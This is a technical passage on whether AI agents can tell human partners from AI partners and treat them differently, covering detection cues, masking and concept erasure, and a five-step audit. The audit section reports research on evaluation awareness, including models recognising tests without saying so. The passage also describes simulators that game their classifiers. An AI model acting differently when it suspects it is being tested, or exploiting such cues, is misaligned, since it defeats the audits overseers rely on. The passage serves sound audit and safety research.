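The students did much better. On the first day, 79.3% of their votes correctly picked out an AI, rising to 86.7% on the second day, even though the doubles then had more personal information to imitate. This measure differs from F1, so the gap is only approximate. The models missed cues that look easy to use, such as message length. The doubles' messages averaged about 33 characters, while the students' averaged fewer than 9.

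The students could also ask questions, which gave them an advantage over the models. One asked what colour the wall was, a question anyone in the room could answer. Messages that exploited the AI's lack of information in this way rose from 3.0% of the total on the first day to 15.4% on the second. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, interrogators who conducted the conversations were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% for people who only read the transcripts. The two groups came from different populations, which may explain part of the difference.

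Like an interrogator, an agent can ask its partner something that people and AIs tend to answer differently, even in a conversation about something else. Its accuracy at identifying partners from transcripts could therefore understate its accuracy during an encounter. Finding out whether it then treats humans and AIs differently requires a separate test.

### People who missed the difference

People can fail to use a cue that is easy to see. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 975 people in which "selectors" chose between human and AI partners. In each round, a selector had 10 points and met two candidates. The selector could ask both the same question, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. The AI candidates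 ran on GPT-4o.

In the first experiment, selectors did not know which candidates were AIs. AIs returned an average of 19.1 points, compared with 11.4 for people. They were also easy to distinguish by message length, which averaged 120 characters for AIs and 48 for people. Always choosing the candidate with the longer reply would have picked an AI in 95.3% of the rounds with at least one AI candidate, including rounds in which both were AIs.

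Yet selectors chose people 45% of the time and AIs 41%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Even in the second half of the game, they chose an AI in only 62.9% of the rounds that included one. They expected nearly the same return from both types, 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from AIs.

Jiang and colleagues fitted a learning model to these expectations to see what had gone wrong. Selectors were learning from their results but attributing them to the wrong partner type. A generous return from an AI raised their expectations of people, and a disappointing return from a person lowered their expectations of AIs.

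Everyone in the second experiment was told that some candidates might be AIs. When identities were hidden, this made no difference, and selectors again chose both types about equally often. When icons showed which candidates were AIs, selectors chose AIs 36% of the time and people 53% in the first two rounds. In the second half of the game, they chose AIs 54% of the time and people 39%. The labels helped selectors learn what each type was like, and this eventually outweighed their initial bias against AIs.

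The third experiment extended the game from 10 rounds to 18. This time selectors came to favour the AIs even when identities were hidden. In the second half, they chose AIs 50% of the time and people 41%. Some selectors stopped investing, especially those whose expectations were furthest from the actual returns.

The selectors found this difficult because the Bayesian calculation requires knowing how often each type produces each cue, and they did not start with that knowledge. They had to discover that message length was worth noticing while also learning how much the writers of long and short messages returned. They had only 10 rounds to do this in the second experiment and 18 in the third.

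An agent in training has far more opportunity than the selectors to learn how cues relate to a partner's behaviour. With one of their two algorithms, Weis and colleagues collected 20,000 games of 100 rounds in each of 30 training phases. Over that many games, even a weak link between cue and behaviour can affect what the agent learns. A language model that has never trained on the task and meets only a few partners is closer to the selectors' position, so it may overlook cues that a trained agent would use.

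## Removing the cues that reveal partner type

Once the type label is gone, a designer can remove the remaining cues by masking the partner's behaviour before the agent observes it, making AI training partners behave more like people, or altering the agent's network so that it discards information about partner type.

### The limit on what an agent can infer

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, sets a limit on what the agent can work out. Let *X* be everything the partner does, *M* the masked version that reaches the agent, and *Z* anything the agent computes from *M*, such as its internal state or its next move. Then

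I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; M) ≤ I(T; X)

Here *I* is mutual information, the measure that Swisher applied to hiring decisions. The agent cannot learn more about type than its inputs contain, so if *M* contains nothing about type, even the most capable agent can only guess. The mask will therefore still work after the developer upgrades the model. If a mask leaves some information in place, an upgraded model might use it even if the current one cannot.

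*M* has to cover the whole encounter, including the partner's responses to any probing by the agent. The right-hand inequality also assumes that the mask treats human and AI partners alike, which the earlier filter did not do because it left blanks only in people's records.

### Masking what the agent observes

Timing is the easiest cue to mask. If the agent is a language model that sees only text, the designer can delete the timestamps without delaying any replies. If the agent can read a clock, the designer has to deliver every reply a fixed time after the previous message, say 60 seconds. A negotiation with 20 replies then takes at least 20 minutes, and the agent can't tell whether a partner hesitated over an offer or accepted it at once.

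This mask typically fails when a reply comes late. Suppose 5% of people's replies take longer than 60 seconds and AIs' replies never do. Over 20 replies, a person has a 64% chance of being late at least once, and one late reply is enough to identify them as human. The designer can prevent this by also delaying 5% of AI replies past 60 seconds.

A fixed menu replaces free text with a list of permitted messages, such as "I accept" or "I can offer 40". This removes wording, spelling and message length as cues. How much useful information is lost depends on the task. In Trust-and-Split, the coin-sharing game used by Piche and colleagues, players only need to establish who values the coins more, so two messages would be enough. In a purchase, a menu limited to price and quantity would stop a buyer from mentioning that late delivery is fine, and both sides might miss a better deal.

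People and AIs may also choose different items from the same menu. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators with real users. The simulators were fairly similar to people in what they requested and what background they gave, but less similar in communication style and in their *dialogue acts*, such as informing, requesting and affirming. A menu removes differences in style, but the partner still chooses which dialogue act to perform.

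Paraphrasing every partner's messages with the same language model gives them a similar style while keeping conversation open-ended. This adds a model call to each message, and the rewriting may alter a price or drop a condition, so the designer should copy figures and dates across unchanged. The agent also loses any clues in the partner's tone about how willing the partner is to deal.

Paraphrasing preserves what a partner chose to say and in what order. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had 146 people and simulated users plan trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an AI assistant. In every task except gifts, the simulated users asked for a complete plan at the outset more often than people did. People were more likely to work step by step, and paraphrasing each message would preserve that difference.

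Mehri and colleagues' data suggest that a lot of information about partner type would survive paraphrasing. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, then trained a linear classifier on numerical representations of the descriptions. The classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones with 91% to over 99% accuracy, depending on the simulator. These figures probably overstate what would remain, because the descriptions covered politeness and verbosity, which a paraphrase might hide.

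If people make more mistakes than AIs, the designer can match the error rates by adding mistakes to the AIs' moves. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, people cooperated in 80% of rounds and AIs in 98%. Turning about 18% of the AIs' cooperative moves into defections would lower their cooperation rate to 80%, so a single move would carry no information about whether the partner is human or AI. But the combined payoff of a tit-for-tat agent and its AI partner would fall from 5.96 points a round to 5.52.

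Preventing people's mistakes preserves more of the combined payoff. If a confirmation screen halved their defections, people would cooperate in 90% of rounds. The designer would then have to spoil only 8% of the AIs' cooperative moves, and the combined payoff would be 5.78.

However, matching people's average rate of mistakes does not reproduce their pattern of play. People's mistakes may come in clusters, or people may respond differently when the agent defects. Also, the designer controls the AI partners only in training and can't add mistakes to the moves of other companies' agents.

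### How far simulators are from people

Changing AI partners so that they don't reveal they are AI avoids having to mask everything they do. This matters most for user simulators, because developers use them in place of people. An agent that can recognise a simulator could learn to treat simulated users well without learning to treat people well.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much simulators differ from people in customer service. An agent handled the same 165 airline and retail tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

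In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed only a name and a ZIP code when the agent asked for identification, and the exchange took eight turns. A simulator running on GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was also more than twice as likely as people to change its request or suggest an alternative, and simulators in general used less accusatory language than people did. An agent trained with such simulators might learn that users rarely object to being treated badly.

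Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The measures cover style, how users share information, how they seek clarification, how they react to errors, whether the agent succeeds, and how users rate the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

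Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person made it match people less well overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, which is closer to how people write, but the share of its messages containing a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. Its score on the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work. Four models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, also below GPT-5-mini's original score.

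The people in this experiment played customers with invented problems, which may have made them more patient than real customers. If so, the true gap is larger.

Mixing several simulators makes simulated users slightly more like real ones. Mehri and colleagues sorted conversations into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and measured the difference between how real and simulated users were distributed across them, with zero meaning identical distributions. On coding tasks, two groups of real users differed by 0.028, while Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from real users by 0.246. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced this to 0.226. A mixture helps only if the simulators make different errors. Pairing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave 0.346, worse than the 0.297 for Gemma alone.

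### Simulators that look human on average

A simulator can match people on many averages and still be easy to detect. In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. They built three simulators. The first followed a prompt, the second also received three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the human data. The second and third came closer to people than the prompt-only simulator on measures such as conversation length and how often users rejected a recommendation.

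Meshi and colleagues then trained a language model to distinguish human conversations from simulated ones. It was 99% accurate, and on average it gave the simulated conversations a 0.4% probability of being human. Even a classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was 92% accurate.

Before training on examples, the language model was only 57% accurate. So simply asking an agent whether its partner is a person or a simulator could greatly underestimate how well it could learn to tell them apart if training rewarded it for doing so.

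One classifier may detect a simulator that another classifies as human. When Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier only on the prompted simulator, it classified about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator's own conversations identified them perfectly. A designer who tests a new simulator with an old classifier could therefore wrongly conclude that the cues were gone.

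The two simulators that used human data did better on a test that may matter more for cooperation. Meshi and colleagues built them using only conversations with a helpful recommender, then paired them with a recommender designed to be unhelpful. Like people, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations. The simulator that relied on a prompt adapted less realistically. A simulator that sounds human but never objects to bad treatment could still teach the agent to exploit people.

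### Training simulators against a classifier

The obvious next step is to reward simulators for fooling a classifier. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator when a language-model judge cannot tell its reply from the real user's. Their results suggest that this works better than rewarding it for matching the user's exact reply.

But the simulator may learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses instead of behaving like a person. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained against a fixed classifier maximised their reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The proposed remedy is to retrain the classifier periodically on the simulator's latest conversations so that it can detect each new trick.

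Ordinary logs record what users wrote but not why, so *MIMESIS* (2026) also trains its simulators on people's own reports of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the answer. It then trains the simulators by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward for realistic behaviour.

Part of the gap may come from using chat assistants to play people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with the base models they were made from, which have learned only to continue text, most of it written by people. On three collections of conversations, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure of how closely two sets of texts match, where 1 is a perfect match. The assistants scored substantially lower. In a travel-planning task, assistants playing the user also put three to seven times as many preferences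 into each message as people or base models did.

Base models sometimes drift off topic or forget what the user wanted. To limit this, Kang and colleagues had a base model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose one without editing it. The chosen replies resembled human text almost as closely as the base model's unfiltered replies did.

Kang and colleagues also propose applying the classifier to the agent that the simulator will train. The classifier would use the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing a conversation, to predict whether the user was a person or a simulator. The simulator would earn reward for making the two indistinguishable, and the classifier would be retrained after each update to the simulator. They argue that an agent could otherwise recognise simulated users and apply what it learned in training only to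 them.

Nobody has tested this proposal yet, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably need a very large set of real conversations. They expect it to stop the agent from telling people and simulators apart, but one classifier's failure to distinguish them would not show that the information is gone. Older research on text classifiers ran into this problem.

### Training the agent against an adversary

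Instead of changing its partners, a designer can train the agent to discard information about them. The agent's network turns an input *x* into an internal representation *h(x)*, and a later part of the network, *c*, uses that representation to choose an output. The designer adds a second network, the adversary *a*, which tries to predict partner type from *h(x)*. The two have opposing objectives:

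Adversary: minimise L(a(h(x)), T)

Agent: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), T)

*L* measures prediction error, *y* is the correct output for the task, and λ sets the weight on defeating the adversary. The agent learns to do the task well while making the adversary fail. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the designer would replace the task error with the negative of the agent's reward. Training the adversary requires each partner's true type, but the agent never receives it as an input.

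Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this method on tweets. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify a tweet's sentiment as positive or negative, with the author's race as the protected attribute. Half the authors were labeled Black and half white, so guessing an author's race would be right 50% of the time. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words.

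The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the information had gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The same thing happened with other attributes, and with a task that asked whether a tweet mentioned another user:

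| Task and attribute | Attribute recovered, no adversary | Attribute recovered after adversarial training | Task accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but never all of it. One likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that training keeps changing to make its predictions worse, while a classifier trained afterwards learns from a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg also found signs that rare words were partly responsible, perhaps because training had too rarely adjusted how the network handles them.

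Stronger adversaries helped only a little. With five adversaries at once, a new classifier still recovered race with 54.8% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the sentiment task. Setting λ to 5 also reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing.

These networks were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about a modern agent. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes removal by such adversaries as often incomplete and their training as sometimes unstable. A designer should therefore ignore the adversary's final score and judge the result with new classifiers trained after the agent is frozen.

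### What linear erasure guarantees

Another approach edits the representation of a trained network, without an adversary trained alongside it. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier relied on, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict the attribute.

LEACE, published in 2023, does this in a single step with a formula, given here in the form used by *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026):

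r(h) = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how its components vary together. Σ^(+1/2) rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the direction in which the two types differ on average, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling before the formula subtracts the result. With two types, LEACE removes at most one direction. It distorts the representation as little as possible while removing all covariance with the attribute (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026).

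The result is *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than one that ignores the representation. Unlike a low adversary score, this is a mathematical guarantee for the data used to calculate the edit. For partner type, the average representation is then the same for human and AI partners.

Representations of human and AI partners can have the same average and still differ in ways that reveal the partner's type. In an earlier example, message length and formality revealed partner type only in combination. If the representation consisted of those two features, its average would already be the same for both types. LEACE would therefore remove nothing, yet a nonlinear classifier could identify every partner. The layers of an agent's network after the edit are also nonlinear, so the agent itself might recover the type.

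Recent methods also try to defeat nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, which keeps only some dimensions of the representation. The attribute becomes steadily harder to recover as LEOPARD keeps fewer dimensions, and in some settings classifiers do little better than guessing. But discarding dimensions may also remove information the task needs.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) measured this trade-off by removing the attribute gradually and tracking how much useful information was lost. Its method, Obliviator, preserved more useful information than earlier methods for the same amount of erasure. It also did less damage to representations from more capable models, which separate attributes more cleanly. That is encouraging for agents built on large models, but these methods erased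 attributes such as gender from text, not partner type from an agent during a negotiation.

### Why complete removal has a cost

If humans and AIs behave differently in ways the agent is supposed to respond to, no method can remove all information about type without a loss. Suppose the agent's representation *Z* contains enough information to work out the partner's conduct *K*. By the data-processing inequality,

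I(T; Z) ≥ I(T; K)

If conduct differs by type, the right-hand side is above zero, so the left-hand side is too. The only way to bring the left-hand side to zero is to make the agent's knowledge of its partner's conduct less accurate.

In the tit-for-tat example, the agent's memory of the last move would carry no information about partner type only if it recorded cooperation equally often for humans and AIs. To achieve this, the agent could misremember about 18% of the AIs' cooperative moves as defections, or 90% of people's defections as cooperation, or some mixture of the two. The first error would lead it to punish some AIs that had cooperated, and the second would lead it to overlook most human defections, including deliberate ones.

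Elazar and Goldberg's data show a similar tradeoff. In a second version of the sentiment experiment, they made race and sentiment correlate, so each helped predict the other. Without an adversary, a new classifier recovered race with 73.5% accuracy, up from 64.5% when the two were unrelated. The best defence, five adversaries at once, reduced this to 58.6%, but accuracy on sentiment fell from 79.5% to 71.5%. When race and sentiment were unrelated, the same defence had lowered sentiment accuracy by less than four points.

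Some newer methods try to protect the useful part. SPLINCE, a relative of LEACE, gives the same guarantee against linear classifiers while preserving the covariance between the representation and the correct output. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* goes further and removes the attribute separately within each category of the task. For an agent, the categories would be kinds of conduct, and the aim would be

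I(T; Z | K) = 0

Among partners who behaved alike, the representation would then contain no information about which were human and which were AI. This suits conduct-conditional parity, because the agent could still respond to defections but would have no other information for telling humans from AIs.

The designer has to define conduct before erasing any cues, and each category needs enough examples of both humans and AIs. If conduct means only the partner's last move, there are two categories. If it means the exact sequence of the last ten moves, there are 1,024, and many would contain few humans or none. A broader summary, such as the partner's cooperation rate, would make the categories usable, but the agent would lose any other details of the partner's behaviour that differ between humans and AIs.

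## Testing whether an agent infers partner type and acts on it

After removing every cue they could find, a designer still has to check what the trained agent does with the cues that remain. This check can reveal three different things that are easy to confuse.

| Possible finding | Test | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Partner type is recoverable from the agent's inputs or activations | Train a new classifier on them | Concluding that the agent uses the information |
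| The agent holds a belief about partner type | Ask for its estimate in a separate run | Concluding that it held this belief during the encounter |
| The belief changes how often the agent cooperates | Change the cues, or the agent's internal representation of type, and watch its choices | Concluding that any response to a cue is a response to type |

*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the Turing test. It compares the linguistic features that distinguish human from AI text with the features that human and AI interrogators rely on. A feature can distinguish the two well without affecting the interrogators' verdicts, and interrogators can mistake a feature typical of AI text for a sign of a human, or the reverse.

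Much of the evidence on how well such tests work comes from research on *evaluation awareness*, a language model's recognition that someone is testing it. Nobody tells the model whether it is in a test, but it can infer this from cues and may change its behavior. An agent that has to guess its partner's type is in a similar position.

Before auditing the real agent, the auditor should run the tests on an agent known to treat humans and AIs differently. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, includes a model trained to make such reports to check that its tests would detect them. Here, a designer could train an agent by rewarding it for cooperating with AIs and defecting against humans, without telling it which partners are which. If the tests find nothing in that agent, finding nothing in the real one is only weak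 evidence that it treats humans and AIs alike.

### Step 1: train a fresh classifier

The auditor records encounters with partners of known type, freezes the agent, and trains a new classifier to predict type from the records. The classifier has to be new because Elazar and Goldberg found that an adversary used in training can miss information that a later classifier recovers. The test set should contain only partners the classifier has never seen, because otherwise the classifier may just recognise individuals.

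It helps to train separate classifiers to predict partner type from the partner's conduct, the agent's full input, and the agent's activations, because conduct alone can reveal a lot. In the earlier tit-for-tat example, people cooperated in 80% of rounds and AIs in 98%. After nine moves, 87% of people will have defected at least once, compared with 17% of AIs. A classifier that labels partners human if they have ever defected, and AI otherwise, would be right 85% of the time. So if a classifier predicts partner type from the agent's activations with 85% accuracy, those activations may encode only the partner's moves, which the agent is supposed to respond to.

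Researchers often analyze activations with a *linear probe*, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses such probes to distinguish human from machine writing. An agent built on a language model may therefore represent this distinction even if its task never required it.

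Probes can also succeed by detecting surface features of the text, such as its length. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. The probe they chose for further experiments had an AUC of 0.816. They compared it with a random direction in the activations, which scored 0.517, and with classifiers that used only prompt length (0.584) or the number of special characters (0.598). An auditor testing whether an agent infers partner type needs similar comparisons, starting with message length.

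Another control is to shuffle the type labels and retrain the probe. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* did this 200 times for a probe that was 95.8% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. No shuffled version did as well, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the score. A low score is harder to interpret, because a linear probe gives only a lower bound on the information present.

### Step 2: ask the agent in separate runs

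If the agent can answer questions, the auditor can copy the transcript of an encounter into a new run and ask the agent how likely it is that the partner is an AI. Asking during the encounter could change the agent's next move by prompting it to think about the partner's type when it otherwise wouldn't. The auditor should vary the wording and ask both "human or AI" and "AI or human", in case the agent tends to choose the first option.

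In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete transcripts and judged whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. They classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, and 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Their reasoning suggested they relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

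These figures measure what GPT-5.2 can work out when asked, not whether it had worked this out while producing the transcripts. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) say that a model's accuracy when prompted is probably close to an upper bound on its awareness. Unprompted mentions of being tested give a lower bound.

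The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated in 11.0% of interactions, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. An auditor who searches an agent's reasoning for words like "human" or "bot" could make the same mistake.

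Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether activations could reveal awareness that a model leaves unstated. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They labelled each response by whether it contained the sign, and tried to predict that label from activations recorded before the sign appeared.

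The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, and on two of them its confidence interval included 0.5, the score for guessing. A method that translates activations into likely words reached a median of 0.717, and one that trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. On one benchmark, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. An auditor whose scripts open differently for human and AI partners could get a similarly high AUC that is no evidence that the agent inferred its partner's type.

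The section sign is an imperfect measure of belief, so the probes may be somewhat better than these scores suggest. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where that model had suspected someone was testing its intentions. The experiment also used only one model. Even so, an auditor cannot rely on current probes to tell what an agent believed in a particular encounter.

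### Step 3: replay the same conduct with different cues

To show that the partner's type affects the agent's choices, the auditor has to change the cues about type while keeping the partner's behavior the same. The first two steps cannot show this.

This test is based on the *matched-guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two languages or dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "they be feelin too real" becomes "they feel too real". They put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to words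 like "intelligent".

They also described trials to the models in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. On average, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so these rates are out of date, but the method is still in use.

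To apply it to partner type, the auditor takes a recorded encounter and keeps every move, offer and figure. They rewrite the partner's messages in the style of the other type and adjust the reply times to match. The agent then chooses its next move from each version. The effect of the cues is

q = log P(C | history with AI cues) − log P(C | same history with human cues)

where *C* is cooperation. If the agent would cooperate with probability 0.80 after the AI version and 0.75 after the human version, *q* is 0.065 in natural logarithms. A *q* of zero means the cues made no difference. The auditor should rewrite human partners as AIs and AI partners as humans, because rewriting can leave traces of its own.

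Hofmann and colleagues took two further precautions that also apply here. They used several prompts, since small changes in wording can change a model's answers unpredictably. They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, because speakers of different dialects tend to write about different things. People and AIs may likewise raise different topics in a negotiation. A test that matches all the content will miss any discrimination based on those differences, while a test with unmatched content cannot separate the effects of content from those of style.

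Later studies have found dialect effects in newer models and other languages. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 existing tweets in African American English that already had standard American versions. They added versions in Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which a language model wrote and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked. They asked ten open models to assess the speakers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Compared with standard American English, the models associated negative adjectives more strongly with African American English and Nigerian Pidgin, and less strongly with Nigerian Standard English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias in both word associations and decisions.

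The replications' results on explicit labels differ from those of Hofmann and colleagues. In the 2024 experiments, models gave much more favourable associations when the prompt named African Americans than when it used the dialect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive associations for the named group and only negative ones for the dialect. But all the models in *Aligning to What?* (2025) gave unfavourable associations when the prompt named African Americans. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that naming the dialect made bias worse. In the German study's association task, naming the dialect had the larger effect in 70% of the 44 comparisons with a significant difference. Some of the disagreement may arise because naming a dialect differs from naming a race, but that does not explain the results of *Aligning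 to What?*, which also named the race.

An auditor therefore cannot use an agent's response to labels to predict its response to cues, and has to test both. Kondapally and colleagues also found more bias when a model compared two texts side by side than when it rated them separately. If an agent chooses between partners, the audit should include that choice.

An agent may respond to typing errors because they make text hard to read, without inferring anything about who wrote it. Abdullah and Orji's results show how difficult this is to rule out. They measured *perplexity*, or how unexpected a model finds a text. Across their four varieties of English, perplexity correlated with negative associations at 0.92, although four data points are very few. Nigerian Pidgin also made the models more likely to describe a roommate as loud and more likely to describe the same roommate as quiet, which looks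 more like a reaction to unfamiliar text than a stereotype.

As a baseline, Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect statement with a trivial preference, such as liking red or blue. Even this changed the models' answers, and the effects of dialect were only modestly larger. An auditor needs a similar baseline of trivial edits, such as replacing "Tuesday" with "Wednesday" in a message where the day doesn't matter.

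Another useful control is an edit that is just as odd but suggests the other partner type. Stray formatting code, for example, is as unexpected as a typing error but suggests an AI instead of a human. If both make the agent less cooperative, it is probably reacting to messy text rather than to the partner's type.

The auditor can apply Prince and Schwarcz's test for proxies by stating the partner's type in the prompt and repeating the swap. If typing errors no longer reduce cooperation, the agent was probably using them as a proxy for the partner's type. The test works only if the agent believes the label and has learned how to respond to such labels, which is doubtful for an agent trained without them.

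### Step 4: compare cooperation at equal conduct

A replay tests only the agent's next move, because the recorded partner can't react if the agent does something new. Small differences in that move may grow or cancel out over a whole encounter. To test for conduct-conditional parity, the auditor therefore has to run new encounters and compare how much the agent cooperates with humans and AIs that behaved alike.

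This takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cooperation rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the 5% significance level, the number of independent interactions needed with each type is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 80% and 75%, this gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090.

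| Cooperation with AIs | Cooperation with humans | Interactions needed with each type |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 |

The interactions have to be independent, and rounds played with the same partner usually are not. Suppose each encounter lasts ten rounds and the agent's choices within an encounter have a correlation of 0.3. The auditor then needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many rounds as if every round were independent, or about 400 rounds with each partner type instead of 109.

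Simulated partners create the same problem on a larger scale. A thousand encounters with one user simulator mostly show how the agent treats that simulator, and provide little evidence of how it treats people. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) ran 11,480 episodes in which models controlled robots or advised on what a robot should do. Because the episodes came from only eleven tasks, he based his uncertainty estimates on differences between tasks. Abdullah and Orji had 582,400 scores from 260 sets of sentences and did not base any claim on statistical significance alone.

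The test needs even more rounds when it depends on something partners rarely do. In the tit-for-tat example, AIs defect in 2% of rounds, so collecting 1,090 responses to an AI's defection takes about 54,500 rounds, even if every round is independent. The auditor can avoid this by scripting some AI partners to defect at chosen points, provided they otherwise behave like the AIs the agent will meet.

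Replays need less data because each encounter serves as its own comparison. Suppose that swapping the cues changes the agent's choice in 10% of pairs, against humans in 7.5% and in their favour in 2.5%. That is also a five-point gap, but about 310 pairs are enough to detect it. The advantage disappears if most of the changes come from randomness in how the agent picks its moves, so the auditor should compare the agent's choice probabilities directly wherever the model provides them.

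An audit that finds no significant difference in how an agent treats humans and AIs has not shown that the agent treats them equally. With 100 interactions with each partner type, the audit would usually miss a five-percentage-point gap in cooperation rates. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable, then test whether the true gap is smaller. If the agent cooperates with both types 80% of the time, showing that the gap is under five points takes about 1,100 independent interactions with each.

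A real gap in how an agent treats people and AIs that behave alike can still have a cause other than partner type. The earlier agent had such a gap because its tasks were to haggle with people and schedule meetings with AIs. Conversely, an agent that infers type and acts on it may show no overall gap if it favours people in some situations and AIs in others.

### Step 5: alter the internal type direction

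The last test changes the agent's representation of its partner without changing the input. The auditor averages the agent's activations over encounters with AIs, then subtracts the average over encounters with humans. Adding this difference to the agent's activations during an encounter should make the partner seem more like an AI to the agent, and subtracting it should make the partner seem more like a human. If the agent's choices then change, its representation of partner type probably affects them.

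Human and AI partners should behave alike in the encounters used to compute the two averages. If people defected more, the direction would partly represent defection, and adding or subtracting it could change how often the agent cooperated for that reason alone.

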